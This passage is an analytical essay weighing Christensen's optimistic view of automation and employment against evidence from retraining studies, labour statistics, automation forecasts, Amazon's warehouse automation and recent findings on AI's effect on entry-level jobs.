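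The same three economists later studied displaced workers in Washington State who attended community college. They estimated in 2005 that a year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9 per cent for men and 13 per cent for women. A year of technical, mathematical or scientific courses raised earnings by about 14 per cent for men and 29 per cent for women, while less technical courses raised them little or not at all. People chose their own courses, so part of the difference may reflect differences between the students.

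A man who earned $50,000 before losing his job would earn $37,500 after a 25 per cent loss. A year of technical courses would raise that by 14 per cent, to $42,750, so he would recover 42 per cent of what he lost, before counting the pay he gave up while studying.

Large public programmes have a weaker record. In a national experiment, Kenneth Fortson and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned job seekers in 28 areas to different levels of help under the Workforce Investment Act, then the main federal job-training law. One-to-one help from staff raised earnings, but adding access to training funds made little difference within 30 months. Many people in the comparison groups found training elsewhere, so the experiment tested federal funding more than training itself.

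Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, is closer to what Christensen has in mind, and the two main studies of it disagree. Peter Schochet and colleagues (2012) found that participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year than similar unemployed workers. Benjamin Hyman, in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), compared near-identical groups of workers who got different decisions partly by luck, because some government investigators approve more applications than others. He found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, though the yearly gain had vanished by the end. Hyman's method better accounts for the possibility that people with poor prospects are more likely to join, so his result deserves more weight. It suggests that retraining can help for several years, but that workers may need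 it more than once in a career.

The best results come from programmes that train people for particular jobs in a local industry, with employers involved. Sheila Maguire and colleagues (2010), in *Tuning In to Local Labor Markets*, reported a trial of three such programmes that randomly assigned 1,286 applicants to training or a control group. The trainees earned 18 per cent more than the control group over two years and 29 per cent more in the second year. But most were low-paid job seekers, and it is harder to raise the earnings of someone who has just lost a well-paid job they had held for twenty years.

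The proposals partly match this evidence. Trade-school courses in robot maintenance are technical and lead to identifiable jobs, and the paid training near factories that Yanco and colleagues want to expand is also linked to employers. There is much less evidence for general calls for lifelong learning. But the successful programmes screened their applicants, often for reading and arithmetic, and turned away those who were not ready. The trials therefore offer little evidence about the people Christensen was most worried about in 2016, those without the schooling to start training.

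## His optimism compared with gloomier forecasts

The number of people who need retraining depends on how many jobs automation eliminates and how many new ones appear elsewhere. Christensen's sharpest public quarrel over this question began on 13 January 2013, when CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast "March of the Machines", the report he attacked at the Chicago trade show. Its main guests were the MIT professors Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who had written *Race Against the Machine*, a book on automation.

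### The *60 Minutes* dispute

According to the script of CBS News' *Are robots hurting job growth?* (2013), Brynjolfsson and McAfee wanted to explain why jobs had been so slow to return after the recession. McAfee said that output, profits and investment in equipment had all recovered, but employment had not. Brynjolfsson accepted that technology always creates jobs as well as destroying them, but argued that the pace had picked up, especially for routine, middle-skilled work, and that new jobs were not appearing quickly enough. McAfee added that Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Google were together worth close to $1 trillion but employed fewer than 150,000 people.

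The programme also visited a warehouse in Massachusetts where about 100 employees worked with 69 robots. Its chief executive thought he would need one and a half people to replace each robot, or about 104 more people in all, which would roughly double the staff.

Hand reported that Christensen called the segment one-sided because it reduced the subject to the idea that technology kills jobs. Georgia Tech's *Robot Makers Spread Global Gospel of Automation* (2013) reports his view that automation also creates jobs, which are generally better paid and need more skill. The Association for Advancing Automation, the industry's trade body, complained more specifically that the producers used none of the examples it had given them of companies that automated and then hired, according to the statement Kohn reposted in *March of the Machines*.

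That omission partly supports the charge, but the programme did include Christensen's main argument. Rodney Brooks, whose company made a $22,000 factory robot called Baxter, agreed with the interviewer that the robot cost about $3.40 an hour over its working life, close to a Chinese worker's wage. Philips had moved its main shaver assembly line from China back to the Netherlands because robots there were so economical. The correspondent, Steve Kroft, then said that robots would get most of the jobs that returned to the United States. The arithmetic of reshoring leads to much the same conclusion, and in his talk, as Hand reports it, Christensen does not answer this point.

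Brynjolfsson and McAfee turned out to be wrong about the missing jobs. American unemployment fell from about 8 per cent in January 2013 to about 3.5 per cent at the end of 2019, and the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job rose from about 76 per cent to more than 80 per cent. A slow recovery from a deep recession explains this pattern better than a permanent change in technology does. In 2017, the Economic Policy Institute also disputed that automation was accelerating. If machines were replacing people ever faster, output per worker should have been rising quickly, but productivity and investment in software had both slowed. The mix of occupations had changed more slowly since 2000 than in any period since 1940.

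The two sides also defined robots differently. Kroft counted any machine that can do a person's job, whether hardware or software, including airport kiosks and programs that search legal documents. Tobe (2013), in *CBS News 60 Minutes Provides New Definition of Robots*, objected that the industry's definition requires a machine that moves with some autonomy. Tobe co-founded ROBO Global, an index firm in which Christensen also has an interest. His objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to Christensen's favourite example, which is about office computers.

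### What happened to the typists

To support his typing-pool example, Christensen told IEEE Spectrum in April 2013 that the country had "twice as many administrative professionals" as in the early 1980s, and that they now arranged meetings and travel (Siegel published the extract). He expected 3D printing and other technologies to create new jobs in the same way.

Official statistics do not support the doubling. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, the United States had about 3.9 million secretaries and 0.9 million typists in 1983. By 2013 it had about 2.9 million secretaries and administrative assistants and about 0.1 million typists, a combined fall of more than a third. Office and administrative support as a whole, which includes bookkeepers and receptionists, grew from 16.4 million to nearly 18 million, an increase of less than 10 per cent, while total employment grew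 by more than 40 per cent.

One group did roughly double, from about 11 million to about 23 million. In 1983 the bureau called it "executive, administrative, and managerial", and by 2013 a similar category covered managers and specialists in business and finance. Christensen may have had this group in mind, since its older title includes the word "administrative". But the group covers managers and accountants, not former typists who now book flights, so the figure would not support his story.

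The years since he spoke have been worse for office staff. The bureau's separate survey of employers counted more than 21 million office and administrative support jobs in 2013 and fewer than 19 million in 2023, even though total employment grew. The typing pool is still useful evidence that an economy can add millions of jobs while a large occupation shrinks, but it is poor evidence that people in a shrinking occupation usually move into a larger one of a similar kind.

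### His other evidence for growth

In Chicago, Christensen cited long-term job growth of 12 to 15 per cent from an unnamed study of investment in technology. That figure can hardly apply to the whole Japanese economy in the two decades before his talk, because Japan had between 62 and 63 million people in work in both 1990 and 2012. It might apply to the companies that invested, but such companies often grow by taking customers from competitors, and a study of them alone would miss the jobs that the competitors cut.

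His other source was a 2011 forecast by the market research firm Metra Martech that the robotics industry would create one million new jobs. He cited it in August 2012 while calling fears that robots would replace workers natural but unfounded, according to Georgia Tech's *Robots, Re-shoring and America's Manufacturing Renaissance* (2012). The International Federation of Robotics, which represents robot makers, paid for Metra Martech's research. Days after the *60 Minutes* broadcast, the federation announced a larger forecast of 1.9 to 3.5 million jobs worldwide by 2020, Markoff reported in the New York Times. The chairman of its industrial robot suppliers' group was an executive at Kuka, the German robot maker after which Christensen's professorship at Georgia Tech was named.

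The sponsor is a reason for caution, but a bigger problem is that the forecast counts jobs created without subtracting jobs lost, so it cannot show that robots increase employment. A million new jobs is also a small number, equal to one for every 3,000 of the about 3 billion people who had work worldwide at the time.

### What the forecasts measure

Gloomier forecasts often have the opposite fault. They measure how much work machines could do, which economists call exposure, but leave out the cost of the machines and any new jobs. Suppose a company employs 100 people, and machines could do 47 of their jobs but would be cheaper than people in only 10. The company replaces those 10 people, cuts its prices and wins new orders, so it and its suppliers hire 12 others. Exposure is 47 jobs, displacement is 10 and the net gain is 2, so an optimist and a pessimist could both describe the company accurately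 by citing different figures.

The best-known pessimistic figure comes from *The Future of Employment*, published at Oxford in 2013 by Michael Osborne and Carl Benedikt Frey, who later co-wrote the study of robots and reshoring in Europe. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on the dexterity, creativity and social skill each requires. They concluded that 47 per cent of American employment was in occupations with at least a 70 per cent chance of being automatable, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not estimate how many of those jobs would disappear.

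The lower estimate, 9 per cent, comes from Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn's *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). They used a survey in which workers in 21 countries described their own tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, but Arntz and colleagues found that only about a quarter of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Both teams measured the same thing with the same 70 per cent threshold, so their estimates do conflict. Arntz and colleagues have the better method, because people with the same job title often do different work. Even so, the higher figure persists in public debate, as Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* points out.

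The McKinsey figure of 375 million that Christensen cites in his 2026 roadmap is the top of a range, starting at 75 million, for workers who would have to change occupation by 2030. The McKinsey researchers published it in 2017 and thought that enough new work could appear to make up for the losses if economies grew and invested, so citing it is consistent with Christensen's optimism about net jobs. However, the projection is now nine years old and 2030 is four years away, which makes it a weak basis for planning.

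The newest estimate, Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), finds that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, which make up 34 per cent of working hours, though mostly in limited settings. They cost less than people for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent.

| Forecast | Figure | What it counts |
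| --- | --- | --- |
| Metra Martech, 2011 | 1 million | Jobs created, with no losses subtracted |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 47% of US employment | Jobs in occupations that machines could probably take over |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | 9% of jobs in 21 countries | Jobs that machines could probably take over, judged by workers' own tasks |
| McKinsey, 2017 | 75 to 375 million workers | People who would have to change occupation by 2030 |
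| Anthropic, 2026 | 34% of US working hours | Physical work that robots can do in at least some settings |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 0.3% of US job tasks | Work that robots can do more cheaply than people |

None of these figures is a forecast of net jobs, the quantity Christensen said in 2013 was going up worldwide.

Anthropic's cost estimate should reassure anyone who fears sudden mass displacement, but it is also a problem for Christensen. If robots are rarely cheaper than American workers, they cannot do much to offset American wages. He would probably reply that factories have already automated the tasks where robots save the most money, so those tasks no longer appear in a list of what people do. Anthropic also finds that wages and employment in jobs more exposed to robots fell further, or grew less, over the past 50 years than in other jobs. This is consistent with robots displacing workers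 in particular occupations, but it doesn't show whether robots raised or lowered total employment.

Many roboticists share Christensen's optimism, at least about humanoid robots. About 80 per cent of some 3,000 people at a conference debate in China rejected the idea that humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050, according to Nautilus. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, said the machines can do backflips but still cannot tie a shoe or chop vegetables. The audience knew the technology well, but the vote was only on whether humanoids would replace most workers, so the majority would still be right if robots replaced a third of all workers by 2050.

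### Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport

In 2026 Christensen cited a 30 per cent rise in the need for maintenance staff at Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, but figures for the whole workforce look less encouraging. In *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs With Robots* (2025), Karen Weise of the New York Times used internal company documents to show that Shreveport employed about a quarter fewer people than it would have without automation. With more robots, Amazon expected to need about half as many. It planned to copy the design at about 40 other sites by the end of 2027.

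Both sets of figures can be true. If a warehouse would have needed 2,000 people without the new robots, including 100 in maintenance, a 30 per cent increase adds 30 maintenance jobs. Cutting the total by a quarter, to 1,500, then means losing 530 other jobs. The expected halving is close to what the warehouse on *60 Minutes* had achieved in 2013 with much simpler robots.

According to Weise, Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, and about 600,000 by 2033, while selling twice as many products. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. The figures count avoided hires, not layoffs, and growth has protected existing staff. Christensen reports that Amazon's parcel volume rose from 4.8 billion in 2020 to 6.3 billion in 2024. His claim about complementing workers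 may hold for existing staff, but it does not hold for people who would otherwise have been hired.

The example also fits poorly with the rest of his roadmap. He limits the claim to the near term, and on the next page he gives 2030 as his date for almost complete automation inside the largest companies' warehouses.

### Riek and Irani's objections

In *The Future Is Rosie?* (2025), two of Christensen's colleagues at UC San Diego, the roboticist Laurel Riek and the social scientist Lilly Irani, set out to refute five claims they often hear from technologists: nobody wants the jobs that robots take, labour shortages make automation necessary, machines will augment people rather than replace them, new and better jobs will appear, and everyone will have more leisure. They do not name Christensen in their rebuttals, but he has made versions of at least three of these claims.

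They argue that an employer cannot keep augmentation separate from replacement for long. Staff at the bank JPMorgan Chase and the fragrance company Symrise worked closely with AI tools meant to assist them, and after a year the tools had learned enough to take over key parts of their jobs. This is a serious problem for Christensen's slogan about "empowering people", because a company that buys a machine does not have to use it as its designer intended.

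Riek and Irani also doubt that the new jobs are better. Many robots need people to follow them, free them when they get stuck and repair them, and managers tend to overlook and underpay this work. Staff who supervise self-checkout machines run from one to the next entering override codes. Riek and Irani write that working at a pace set by algorithms has led to high injury rates at Amazon. They contrast American machine shops, where engineers dictate every step, with a workshop in Chemnitz, Germany, where a strong union helps skilled machinists decide for themselves how to use automated tools. In their view, the quality of a job depends more on workers' power than on the technology.

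The best reply is that much of this concerns the quality of jobs rather than their number. A robot that constantly needs help creates work, even if it is unpleasant to work with. Riek and Irani also claim that displacement has outweighed the creation of new work for 30 years. That finding comes from the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, who compared how much automation reduced demand for labour with how much new tasks increased it. They were not counting all jobs, and American payrolls grew from about 102 million in 1987 to about 147 million in 2017. Growth in the population and economy accounts for much of that increase, so it does not prove Christensen right either.

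In his 2026 roadmap, Christensen moves some way towards Riek and Irani's position. He asks robot designers to make AI decisions explainable, so that workers can supervise and correct robots. Riek and Irani think workers should also have a say in whether a robot comes into the workplace at all.

### AI, entry-level work and unemployment

Recent evidence of displacement comes mostly from office jobs. Nautilus cites a 16 per cent decline in certain entry-level positions since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The figure comes from the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, now at Stanford, with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used payroll records to follow workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service.

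The decline is relative to young workers in less exposed occupations. If employment there had grown by 10 per cent, a relative decline of 16 per cent would mean an actual fall of about 8 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for company-wide problems, which makes AI a plausible cause, but technology firms had also hired heavily before 2022 and then cut back. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption in the overall mix of occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. Both findings can be right, because young people in the most exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

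Layoffs show a similar pattern. Meta cut 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its staff, in 2026 to concentrate on AI, and other companies, including Amazon, cited AI's efficiency when they made mass cuts, according to Nautilus. These explanations may overstate AI's role, since blaming AI sounds better to investors than blaming poor sales. On the other hand, layoff figures exclude graduates whom companies decided not to hire.

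American unemployment is still about 4 per cent, as Goldberg told Nautilus. At the debate in China, the robotics entrepreneur Andra Keay argued that the American rate had stayed roughly constant through the arrival of cars, computers and mobile phones, and the share of the audience voting against mass replacement rose to 90 per cent. But the rate has varied widely, reaching about 25 per cent in 1933 and 10 per cent in 2009, though not because of new machines. It also excludes people who have stopped looking for work, such as an older driver who gives up after a layoff.

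Evidence about office software is of little use for predicting how quickly robots will displace people. A company can give thousands of employees an AI model in a day, while Christensen puts the cost of integrating a typical industrial robot at $150,000 to $300,000 on top of the hardware. But he used office computers himself to argue that robots would create jobs, so he cannot consistently dismiss evidence about office AI when it is less favourable.

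Office AI more directly affects where displaced workers can go. Anthropic estimates that robots or language models could do the tasks that take up about 80 per cent of working time. Someone who lost a factory job in the 1990s could look for clerical work, but a warehouse worker who loses their job in 2030 may find that offices are hiring fewer beginners too.
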